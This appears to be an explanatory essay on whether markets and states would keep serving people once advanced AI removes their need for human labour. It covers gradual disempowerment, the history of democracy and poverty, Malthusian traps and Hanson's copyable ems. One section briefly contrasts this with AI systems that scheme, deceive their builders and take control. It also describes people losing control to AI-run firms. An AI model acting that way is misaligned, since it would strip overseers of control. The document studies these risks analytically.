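# Whether institutions would keep serving human welfare under advanced AI

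## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

Most governments pay for schools. One explanation is that they need what schools produce: clerks who can read, engineers, nurses, soldiers who can follow a manual, and the taxes that skilled people later pay. Another is that voters want schools for their children, and most people think every child should have an education whatever it does for the economy. Both are probably true in most countries, and as long as both are reasons to fund schools, nobody has to decide how much each one matters.

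Several historians and AI researchers have argued that ordinary people gain a lot from markets and states because markets and states need them, and that they would gain much less once that need ended. Advanced AI, which here means AI and robots able to do nearly all economically and militarily useful work at lower cost than people, could end it. A government with such machines would gain no useful workers by teaching children, so schools would stay open only if voters and their values were enough to keep them open. Much the same applies to wages, pensions, public health and the vote.

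Welfare-serving arrangements are institutions that in practice direct a large share of resources to the wellbeing of most people, whether or not anyone intends it. Examples include labour markets, public schooling, social insurance and democratic government. Dependence means that an institution needs human work, skill, taxes or military service to function.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on a distinction between two things that keep institutions useful to people. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking, suing or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve people because it depends on them, whether or not anyone intends it. Parents who vote out a mayor for closing a school exercise explicit influence. A finance ministry that funds the school because it expects higher tax receipts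 in twenty years shows implicit alignment, and it would have the same reason to pay if the parents had no vote. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

Proponents of this argument say states provided schooling because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, but it is less clear how much of actual schooling this need explains. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) accepts that the need made universal education attractive to rulers. But he notes that the investment took decades to pay off, and that its gains were spread so widely that a single factory owner had little to gain from it.

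Once an institution no longer needs people, it could persist, erode or fail. A school system persists if children are still taught at least as well as before and their parents can still get the teaching changed. It erodes if it stays open but its share of public money shrinks or parents' complaints stop having any effect. It fails if families can no longer get the schooling they used to get. Erosion can be a purely relative loss, in which people's share of wealth or influence falls even if living standards rise, whereas failure is an absolute loss, in which people can obtain less than before.

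### Four premises

A convenient name for the worry is the exception argument, since it treats the present as an exception. It has four premises:

1. Welfare-serving arrangements are recent and rare in human history.
2. Dependence on people largely sustains them.
3. Advanced AI would remove that dependence.
4. Nothing else would sustain them once it had gone.

If all four hold, the arrangements will erode or fail.

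The spread of democracy illustrates the historical premise. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* counts five electoral democracies in 1900 and 90 in 2022. Such a recent increase raises the question of what changed, and whether that could change back. Recency alone proves little, since vaccination is recent too and nobody expects people to forget it.

Premise 2 is plausible only for people who can withhold what an institution needs, by striking, emigrating, dodging taxes or refusing to fight. Dependence alone has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave plantations, for example, depended completely on their workers. The premise also combines two claims that von Knebel separates, one about why rulers first extended rights and the other about why those rights have lasted. A government might have introduced mass schooling to get soldiers but keep it today for other reasons.

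Premise 3 requires full automation, meaning that producing goods, governing and fighting no longer take human labour. All three must be automated, because a state with robot factories and a conscript army still has to keep its conscripts willing to fight.

The argument depends as much on premise 4, that nothing else would sustain the arrangements, as on premise 3. As an illustration, someone might accept the first two premises, give premise 3 a 90 per cent chance of being true, and give premise 4 a 30 per cent chance if premise 3 holds. The whole argument would then have a 27 per cent chance of being sound. Halving confidence in either premise would halve confidence in the conclusion, but forecasts of AI progress bear only on premise 3. Factories and mass armies may have been needed only to establish the welfare state, which would count against premise 4, or they may still be needed to sustain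 it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, come close to directly denying premise 4. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who saw real pressure on wages and real concentration of capital, projected both forward and predicted crisis. Democratic governments built welfare states instead, and wages are now far higher than in his time. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to keep correcting such pressures under advanced AI, provided people update these institutions, perhaps radically. One of their examples is AI voters, which anyone could copy by the million.

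The comparison is a reason not to project a trend forward while assuming institutions stay fixed. It is weaker evidence about premise 4, because the governments that proved Marx wrong needed workers and soldiers the whole time. Their history can't show what elections achieve when a state needs neither.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for expecting premise 4 to hold:

- The links between institutions carry harmful influence as readily as good influence. The tobacco industry used its money on both governments and public attitudes.
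- Using one institution to repair another can shift the burden. If a state supports its citizens out of taxes on AI profits, they no longer fund it, and it gains economic leverage over them.
- The incentives to replace people are general. Companies, ministries and armies all face them, so there may be no unaffected institution left to do the correcting.

The argument rests on a mechanism and historical illustrations, and how strong the mechanism is remains an open question. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list measuring human influence among the work still to do. The two camps disagree mainly about whether voting and law have force of their own or get it from people's usefulness.

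If the pessimists are right, reforms need to come early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the number of tokens it processes (the small units of text that language models read and write), and argues that legislators should act before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Goldstein and Salib's view implies less urgency, since democracies could make such corrections as the problems appear.

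### A second route to the same conclusion

Population growth could also end prosperity, whether or not institutions depend on people. Average income is total output divided by population, so it rises only while output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, average income rises by about 2 per cent a year and doubles in roughly 35 years. If output grows by 2 per cent and population by 3 per cent, average income falls by about 1 per cent a year and halves in roughly 70 years. If population keeps catching up with output, income ends near the subsistence level, at which a population can just maintain its numbers. The economist Robin Hanson's view of our era as a brief rich interval is an example of this kind of argument.

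Either route could occur without the other. Institutions might keep serving everyone and still have less to distribute per person each decade, unless they also limited population. Or output might grow faster than population while institutions stopped serving most people. A successful defence of democracy would answer the exception argument, but it would not show that output will keep up with population.

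### The fullest statement

Kulveit and colleagues set out the exception argument at greatest length, in six claims about the economy, culture and the state:

1. These systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Explicit influence and implicit alignment keep them that way.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both channels weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want.
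4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems are connected, so trouble in one can worsen another. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy then makes more money.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events. At the extreme they could not feed themselves.

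They call this process gradual disempowerment, meaning a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden seizure of power by AI. They are cautious about the most important step, saying only that outcomes "might" drift as the systems rely less on people. The grim ending follows only if the drift continues. Expecting the drift, rather than just allowing for it, depends on premise 4, the claim that nothing else will hold the systems in place.

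They also concede that states and markets have done appalling things while depending entirely on people. But they argue that this dependence still gave people some influence, and that a system which failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. Part of their argument is therefore that a fully automated regime might survive letting people starve, because it would no longer need their labor.

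Their milder scenario has no such regime. Growth is fast and people live well on investments or state payments, but most economic activity still comes to serve AI operations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a classification of ways in which AI could end or permanently diminish humanity, also allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous while losing their say. It counts this as disempowerment only if it is permanent, so relying on AI, or delegating decisions to it for a time, does not qualify as long as people can still revise the arrangement. This is a useful test for telling convenience from a loss of control, although the people affected may find it hard to know when they can no longer revise the arrangement.

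### Where the idea came from

The idea that modern freedom might be a temporary exception predates worries about AI. The French writer Jean-François Revel opened *How Democracies Perish* (1984 in English) by suggesting that democracy might prove "a historical accident, a brief parenthesis". He expected the West to lose to Communism by the end of the century, as Time's *France* reported when the translation appeared. Within a decade the Berlin Wall had fallen and, as Foreman recalls, Revel was calling democracy inevitable.

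Later writers build on an argument that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made in a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by Edge. Harari argued that medicine reached everybody in the twentieth century because armies and factories needed everybody, and that people were now losing that military and economic value. He called this a possibility to take seriously, not a prophecy. He developed the point in his book *Homo Deus*. In a review of the book, *Superhuman after all*, O'Connell (2016) highlights the passage in which elites conclude that the health of the poor is no longer worth paying for. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applied the idea to government, arguing that automation could undo what industrialisation had done for democracy, and judged a return to dictatorship more likely than not.

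### Three neighbouring worries

The exception argument is easily confused with the fear that AI systems will acquire goals of their own, deceive the people who built them and take control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, separates the two, arguing that people could lose control gradually even if every effort to stop AI systems from scheming succeeded. For example, a company hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so and are winning. When the board later wants to change course against the AI's advice, the share price drops, even though each system has done what its owners asked. Better technical control over individual AI systems would therefore help prevent a deliberate takeover but might do little to prevent a gradual loss of control. 80,000 Hours also notes the hope that well-behaved advanced AI would help people deal with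 the gradual loss.

A second worry is that a few people, either conspirators or an elite that means to exclude everyone else, will use AI to take power. The outcome described by the exception argument doesn't require any such intent, because leaders who wish their citizens well could still lose to competitors who spend less on theirs. The two worries overlap in practice, since a general who doesn't need soldiers has fewer people to persuade.

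Machines have destroyed occupations for two centuries, and people have moved into work that machines could not do. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, grants this but replies that no law of nature guarantees it will continue. His "useless class" is unemployable, not merely out of work. A country with 15 per cent unemployment has a serious problem, but it still depends on the other 85 per cent. For the same reason, the state of the job market for, say, junior programmers is poor evidence for or against premise 3.

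### How far away full automation is, as of late 2026

Current AI does a large part of desk work tolerably well. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government catalogue of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models produced work of minimally sufficient quality on about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on more than 70 per cent. If the trend continues, the success rate will reach 88 to 97 per cent for most text-based tasks by 2030. The study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so it doesn't show how soon machines could build houses, nurse patients or hold territory. Its newest measurement is also a year old, which is a long time in this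 field.

Forecasts of the rest vary widely. In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the 1,580 respondents thought it 50 per cent likely that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the date had been 2061. When respondents were asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098.

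That gap of 56 years is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to take over any occupation. The survey's designers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. The forecast date for occupations has also been moving closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists it as 2164 and then 2116 in the two previous rounds. Only one in ten invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

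Other methods give different dates, partly because they forecast different things. The same review finds that prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, centre on the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026, in which 22 per cent said that AGI already exists and 52 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists are unlikely to agree on what comes next.

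Much depends on whether AI will speed up AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20 per cent chance that, within the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters (skilled generalist forecasters) gave 8 per cent. Progress might also stall, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for tending to assume it won't.

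Economists expect work to remain common for a long time. About 62.6 per cent of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists in a March 2026 study forecast a share of 59 per cent in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55 per cent if it is rapid, with a range of roughly 45 to 61 per cent in the rapid case. The government would still collect taxes on many people's wages, so it would depend on people less than it does today, but still considerably.

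## How recent mass prosperity and democracy are

The exception argument has four premises, and the first, that arrangements that serve human welfare are recent and rare, is the easiest to check. For most of recorded history the typical person was a poor farmer with no vote, and in much of the world that changed within about two centuries. The data vary a lot in quality, though, and the oldest figures are mostly reconstructions.

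### Income, poverty, child deaths and social spending

World income per head is now more than ten times what it was in 1820. The usual source for such figures is the Maddison Project, a University of Groningen database of historical incomes. According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which describes the latest version, a few places grew before 1820, but the world economy accelerated only afterwards.

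The nineteenth-century figures in this series are reconstructions. Our World in Data (2025), which republishes them, warns that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. Comparisons between countries also depend on which year's relative incomes are used as the benchmark. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine three ways of choosing the benchmark and the bias in each. Still, the errors would have to be very large to account for a tenfold rise.

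Earlier levels of prosperity are more disputed. The economist Robert Lucas put incomes in all societies before about 1800 at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, rejects this figure. He measures prosperity by the energy captured per person, including food, fuel and all other forms, and finds slow growth over sixteen thousand years with some long declines. One decline began around 100 CE, and no society regained Roman levels until Song dynasty China did in about 1100.

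Morris agrees that diets and health were typically no better in 1500 than in 4000 BCE, but he estimates from excavated houses that material goods had roughly tripled over four to six thousand years. That is growth of 0.02 to 0.03 per cent a year, whereas a tenfold rise in two centuries requires more than 1 per cent a year. So even on his account the last two centuries are very unusual. Pessimists can also cite the long decline he describes after 100 CE as a precedent, since it shows that a prosperous society can lose its gains for a thousand years.

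Average income can rise while most people stay poor, so poverty is a better test of whether ordinary people gained. Moatsos's *Global extreme poverty* counts people as extremely poor if they could not afford a basket of basic needs. More than half the world was extremely poor from 1820 until 1955. The rate then halved by 2001 and halved again by 2014. An abstract of the same chapter, *Global absolute poverty present and past since 1820* (2021), puts the number of poor people at 757 million in 1820, roughly three quarters of humanity, and 764 million in 2018, about a tenth.

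Researchers disagree about how much extreme poverty has fallen in recent decades. World Bank data show that the share of people in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $3 a day, fell from 47 per cent in 1981 to around 10 per cent today. Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos object in *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* that someone living above that line may still be unable to afford food and shelter at local prices. Moatsos's estimates show less poverty in the nineteenth century than other series do and more in recent decades, so the improvement is smaller, though still very large over two centuries.

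Child mortality fell further, from roughly four in ten children dying before they turned five in 1800 to fewer than one in twenty-five now. The modern figure is based on surveys and birth registers, while the early one is extrapolated from the few countries with usable records. Social spending has the shortest history. In 1900 today's rich countries each spent under 2 per cent of national income on pensions, health, housing and poor relief combined, and they now spend about a fifth on average. This is one of the more reliable series because old budgets survive, but it leaves out most of the world.

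### People living in democracies

The number of people living in democracies depends on how democracy is defined, and two widely used datasets define it differently. The Lexical Index requires an elected government and parliament, voting rights for almost all adults, a political opposition and competitive elections. Regimes of the World uses expert ratings from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its standards for freedom of speech and association are stricter, but a country can qualify even if some groups of adults cannot vote. For example, it classifies Switzerland as a liberal democracy from 1849, although Swiss women could not vote until 1971.

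The Lexical Index figures below come from *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026). The others come from Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021) and *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), both since updated.

| | Lexical Index | Regimes of the World |
|---|---|---|
| People in democracies, 1900 | under 1 million | about 55 million |
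| People in democracies, mid-2010s | about 4.4 billion | 3.9 billion |
| People in democracies, 2025 | about 4 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Democracies at the peak | 130 (2015) | 95 (2016) |
| Democracies in 2025 | 117 | 87 |

Both counts start near zero, and even the higher one covers only 3 or 4 per cent of the world's roughly 1.6 billion people in 1900. Most of today's gap comes from India, which the Lexical Index still counts as a democracy. Regimes of the World has classed it since 2017 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multi-party elections without enough of the freedoms that make them fair. India has 1.4 billion people, so the share of the world living in democracies is about 26 per cent without it and well over 40 per cent with it. Historians can look up whether a country had a parliament or let women vote, but they have to rely on expert opinion to judge whether its press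 is free enough.

Democracy and prosperity did not always arrive together. Much of the recent fall in poverty took place in China, which has no multi-party elections. Premise 1 therefore covers two developments, and one of them could end without the other.

### Garfinkel's outside view

Garfinkel takes an outside view of democracy, which means forecasting from how often similar things have happened, without much theory about why. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were autocracies until the last two centuries. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years. Such states tended to lose their democratic features as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger ones.

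Two centuries is not long for a social trend, and others of that length have reversed. Europeans took up witch-hunting early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel also gives examples of trends that have lasted far longer without reversing, such as the spread of Christianity, Islam and the state.

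In an endnote he gave roughly a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now. He later added a correction saying that this felt too high, partly for reasons from readers' comments, and that his "mostly made-up credence" was now 65 per cent.

The forecast is conditional on at least a million people still existing by then and still largely governing themselves, so it excludes extinction and rule by AI. It is also based mainly on how rare democracy has been, and only secondarily on automation, so people who cite it as a forecast of what AI will do to democracy are misreading it.

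### What age alone implies

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. The rule assumes that we observe the thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so there is a 50 per cent chance that between one quarter and three quarters of that lifetime has passed. The time remaining is three times the present age if one quarter has passed, and a third of the present age if three quarters has. Under this rule, a 200-year-old trend has a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 67 and 600 more years.

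The same assumption gives a chance of 200/(200 + *t*) that the trend lasts at least another *t* years. For a thousand years that is 200/1,200, or one in six. Garfinkel's original number was close to this, although he didn't use the rule and was forecasting a decline in democracy, which could happen without democracy disappearing.

Gott's rule is weak here because people know more about democracy than its age. The rule would give an 80-year-old man an even chance of living to 160, a prediction we reject because we know how long people live. The estimate also depends on the start date chosen. Democracy is about 200 years old if it began with the early American and European elections. If it began in 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to meet all the Lexical Index's conditions, it is 133 years old and the range shrinks to between 44 and 400 more years. The moment at which the rule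 is applied may also not be random, because people tend to ask whether democracy will survive when they already have reason to doubt it.

### Which history to compare with

Readers who replied to Garfinkel questioned his reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the odds. One pointed out that people lived in foraging bands for most of their existence. This reader cited the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account that these bands made decisions together and resisted anyone who tried to dominate, which would make autocracy the recent exception. Another reader answered with newer research suggesting that many prehistoric foragers lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups.

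The reference class could also be narrowed to rich industrial states, where democracy is normal. This is more encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the comparison with Marx, since all of those states needed workers. A third option is to look at other trends that have lasted two centuries and see how many continued. One reader suggested building a database of such trends, and Garfinkel liked the idea. Without one, we have only individual examples, such as the witch-hunts and the world religions, which don't show how often such trends continue.

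Government by consent is also older than counts of democracies suggest. Stasavage (2020) distinguishes modern democracy from what he calls early democracy, in which leaders faced real constraints and had to consult at least some of the people they ruled (*The Decline and Rise of Democracy*). Early democracies were not especially rare in the premodern world, particularly where states were small and weak, though common people usually had much less say than elites.

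Early democracy died out in many places as societies grew, rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced, and people found it harder to leave. This history weakens premise 1, because rulers have often had to ask for consent. But it also gives the pessimists better evidence than rarity, because consultation faded as rulers came to depend less on people's cooperation.

Vaccination, mass literacy and city sewers are all recent but don't seem fragile, though they could still be lost. Reading and running water both became much rarer in western Europe after Roman rule collapsed, because the towns and officials that had used and paid for them were gone. Literacy now has support from parents, employers, churches and people who send text messages, so it could probably survive the loss of any one of these groups. We can't tell whether democracy has as many sources of support from its age alone,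 without knowing what causes it to last.

### Current backsliding

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 74 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 two decades earlier. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

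Weighted by population, the world's average level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1978, because large countries such as India have become less democratic. If every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is that 87 countries are democracies, but 21 are close enough to the threshold that the true number could be from 74 to 95.

Researchers disagree about how often backsliding ends in autocracy. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that backsliding democracies have survived more often than they have broken down. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues in which only a fifth of democracies that started to autocratise avoided breakdown. The essay and the study probably differ over how far a democracy has to slide before it counts as backsliding.

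None of this is much evidence about the effects of advanced AI. The population-weighted average peaked in 2003 and the number of democracies in 2016, well before AI could do much useful work, and nearly all the governments involved still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If anything, the decline counts slightly against a strong version of premise 2, since it shows that democracy can weaken while states still depend on people.

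A democratic recovery would be equally poor evidence against the exception argument. More than half of the world's democracies broke down in the 1930s, and many countries became less democratic in the 1960s and 1970s. Democracy later reached new highs both times, but governments still needed workers and soldiers then. A better test would be whether democracy is weaker in states that need their people less.

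### Why the cause matters more

Most states in history ruled over poor people and gave them no vote, so states do not naturally look after their people. But this history is compatible with very different forecasts, depending on why the last two centuries were different.

If democracy spread mostly as a cultural wave, Garfinkel expects it to recede eventually, as other waves have. If economic conditions produced it, he thinks future economic change is, at best, about as likely to help it as to harm it. If the two explanations are equally likely, and the chance of decline is 80 per cent under the first and 50 per cent under the second, the overall chance is 65 per cent. This matches his revised figure, though he didn't calculate it this way.

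Someone who thinks democracy spread because states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and who expects AI to end that need, should give a much higher number. A number well below 50 per cent would be reasonable for someone who thinks democracy spread because people became richer and better educated, since AI might make people richer still.

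## Prosperity from growth that outruns population

The hope that AI will strengthen democracy by making people richer assumes that average incomes will keep rising. Before about 1800 they barely rose, and the usual explanation is that extra output went into feeding extra people. If population growth catches up with output growth again, mass prosperity could end even if schools, courts and parliaments all keep working.

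### The Malthusian model

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population grows by a constant percentage, like money at compound interest, while the food supply grows by a roughly constant amount each year. Whatever the starting numbers, compound growth eventually overtakes constant additions. Hunger and disease then hold population at the level the food supply can support.

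Economists now usually state the model with three assumptions. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Population grows when income per head is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Technology improves only slowly.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a valley at subsistence level, and output rises with the square root of the number of workers. A better plough then raises output by 20 per cent, so everyone is 20 per cent better off. More children survive, and the population starts to grow. By the time it reaches 1,440, the extra workers have raised output by another 20 per cent, making it 44 per cent higher than before the plough. The population has also grown by 44 per cent, so income per head is back at subsistence level.

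If *A* is technology and *L* is population, output is *A*√*L* and income per head is *A*/√*L*. Population stops growing when income per head equals the subsistence level *s*, which happens at *L* = (*A*/*s*)². Doubling *A* therefore quadruples the population and leaves income at *s*. In this model, the benefits of a fairer government are as temporary as those of better technology, because any gain in income leads to more people. A plague makes the survivors richer for a few generations because each has more land.

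The trap holds only if population can grow fast enough to cancel the gains from better technology. If the valley's technology improves by *g* per cent a year and its population grows by *n* per cent, income per head changes by about *g* − *n*/2 per cent a year. Human populations rarely grow by more than 3 per cent a year for long, so technology improving by more than 1.5 per cent a year would raise income per head. Technology in farming societies improved far more slowly. Hanson estimates that the farming world's population doubled about once every thousand years, or grew by 0.07 per cent a year, and people can easily have enough children to keep up with progress that slow.

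### The escape, and what historians dispute

Industry made the economy grow faster. Hanson puts the doubling time of the industrial economy at about 15 years, or nearly 5 per cent growth a year. Then families began having fewer children as they became richer, the opposite of what the model assumes. This was part of what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first, so population grows quickly for a few generations, and birth rates fall later. Faster growth and smaller families together let average incomes keep rising.

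The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that Malthus mistook the opening phase of this transition for a permanent law. So far, every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once. Devereaux expects world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

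He also doubts that the model describes farming societies well. Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises in the long run, but these populations grew so slowly that an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the limit. If the valley's population grew by 0.1 per cent a year, the gains from the plough would take about 365 years to disappear. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began and has never settled at a limit.

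Income measured in food also leaves out much of what makes life better. Devereaux compares two people who each eat 3,000 calories a day. One has a tiled roof, plenty of pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a thatched mud hut and fetches water from the village well. Once a society can feed people who don't farm, some of them will make things that ordinary households can buy. This fits Morris's evidence that households gained goods while diets hardly improved.

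Devereaux accepts that population pressure sometimes had the effects Malthus described. Wages tended to fall as Europe filled up and to rise after the Black Death, although trade routes and crowded cities probably did more than hunger to make the plague so deadly. His objections are convincing against the claim that good institutions never made ordinary people better off before 1800. They are less reassuring about a future population that can double in months, because they depend heavily on human populations growing slowly.

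### Hanson's dream time

*This is the Dream Time*, Hanson's 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is the best-known case for treating our own prosperity as temporary. Hanson takes the name from the dreamtime of Aboriginal belief and uses it for an age in which people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and still live long, comfortable lives. He lists small families and democracy among the choices that will puzzle our descendants.

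Hanson has since connected wealth with values more generally. People in rich countries put more weight on tolerance and self-direction, while people in poor countries put more on conformity, tradition and authority. If income causes this difference, a long fall in income would change what voters want from their institutions, even if the institutions survived. But this is a correlation across countries, and it doesn't show that people who become poorer return to older values.

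His argument about income has two steps, and the first is that growth must end. If income doubled just once a century for a million years, it would double 10,000 times and become about 10^3000 times as large as today, but our galaxy contains only roughly 10^70 atoms. Income would reach the limit much sooner, since it would grow by a factor of 10^70 after about 233 doublings, or 23,000 years.

When the economist Bryan Caplan discussed Hanson's views on Econlib (2011), readers objected that value doesn't have to grow in proportion to atoms, since a better joke or design for a virtual world may use no more matter than a bad one. Hanson answers that the search for better designs will also run into diminishing returns, and that a mind anything like ours can get only so much more out of extra detail.

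If population stopped growing when output did, people could stay rich for as long as their resources lasted. Hanson's argument therefore also requires population to keep growing. He points to groups such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, who have grown much faster than their neighbours. A group of 50,000 people growing by 3 per cent a year would number almost 7 billion after 400 years, however fast other groups grew.

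That calculation assumes that the children stay in the group and want large families too. If couples raise six children each, the group triples every generation. It still grows by half if half the children leave, but stops growing if two thirds do. A defender of Hanson could reply that the children who stay will tend to be those most inclined to have large families, so the group's fertility might stay the same or even rise. Still, the argument concerns centuries, so as long as the population is human, it gives little reason to expect incomes to fall in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

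### Workers who can be copied

Raising a human worker takes about twenty years, and parents pay for much of it without any claim on what the child will earn. Copying a software worker might take minutes, and whoever owns the computer can keep the earnings. So the growth of a software workforce would not be limited by that delay or by the main financial reason people have few children.

Hanson has worked out the economics of brain emulations, which he calls ems. To make one, engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals as the brain does. If the model were good enough, it would behave much as the original person would and could do that person's job. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Current AI systems are not emulations but, like ems, they can be copied by anyone with the files and the hardware.

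Suppose an em can earn $20 an hour, and the computer, electricity and cooling to run it cost $5. Anyone who adds a copy gains up to $15 an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition lowers the wage to barely cover the $5. Human wages for the same work fall too. The economy can still grow very quickly as people build more computers and run more ems on them, but the workers don't get any richer. Hanson expects most ems to spend at least half their waking hours working hard and to earn barely enough to keep running.

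This doesn't require extreme growth rates. If a copyable workforce grew by 10 per cent a year under the valley's square-root rule, with no improvement in technology, output would grow by about 5 per cent a year and income per worker would halve in about 15 years. Technology would have to improve by about 5 per cent a year to keep income per worker level.

Hanson expects the economy to grow much faster, doubling about once a month, mainly because the number of ems would double that often. The group of 50,000 in the earlier example took 400 years to double 17 times and approach 7 billion, while ems would take 17 months. He gets the monthly figure partly by extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth, when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming, and he admits that this relies on a few data points that nobody understands well. The date and the speed are therefore close to guesswork.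 The fall in wages is a much safer inference, provided that copies are cheap and people are free to make them.

### Whether subsistence would be bad

Hanson thinks our distant descendants will be "basically happy" at subsistence level, by which he doesn't mean starvation. Nearly all humans before 1800 lived near that level, and he thinks their lives were often worth living. He is also optimistic about ems because they could work and play in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or pain, and because most would be copies of about a thousand people who were exceptionally good at their jobs and loved them.

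As in Devereaux's comparison of the two diets, workers on the same subsistence income can have very different lives. But the pleasant parts of an em's life would last only if they cost almost nothing or helped the em work better, so it would probably keep virtual scenery but not free afternoons.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes the general problem, using the name of an ancient god for systems that everybody hates and nobody can leave. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each making $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profits. The owners then install filters for $300 a month each, and everyone makes $700. An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. Others copy him. Once 400 filters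 are off, the polluters make $600, less than when everyone filtered. The remaining filter users make $300, and each would still gain by switching off.

Alexander next imagines rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their days making art. The rats multiply until food is short. As Zvi summarizes it in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the only survivors are rats that do nothing except compete and consume. This happens even if no rat dislikes art, because a rat that makes art leaves fewer descendants than one that spends the same hours finding food. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, classes the Malthusian trap as a race to the bottom, in which competitors give up one thing they value after another to keep their place.

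The philosopher Nick Bostrom had applied similar reasoning to uploaded minds in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one of his scenarios, minds that spend time on hobbies, friendship and play lose out to minds that only work. In another, minds cut costs by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules bought from specialists, until nothing conscious is left. The result could be a technologically advanced civilisation containing nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom offered these scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions, to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards things we value. It may have done so in the past only because play and curiosity happened to be useful.

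This is a serious difficulty for Hanson's optimism. His ems are happy because happy, enthusiastic people are productive, which may well be true of human minds. Hanson could reply that the first ems would be close copies of people, so the features that make human workers effective would probably occur together in ems too. But that reassurance would weaken the longer competition continued and the more engineers learned about changing minds.

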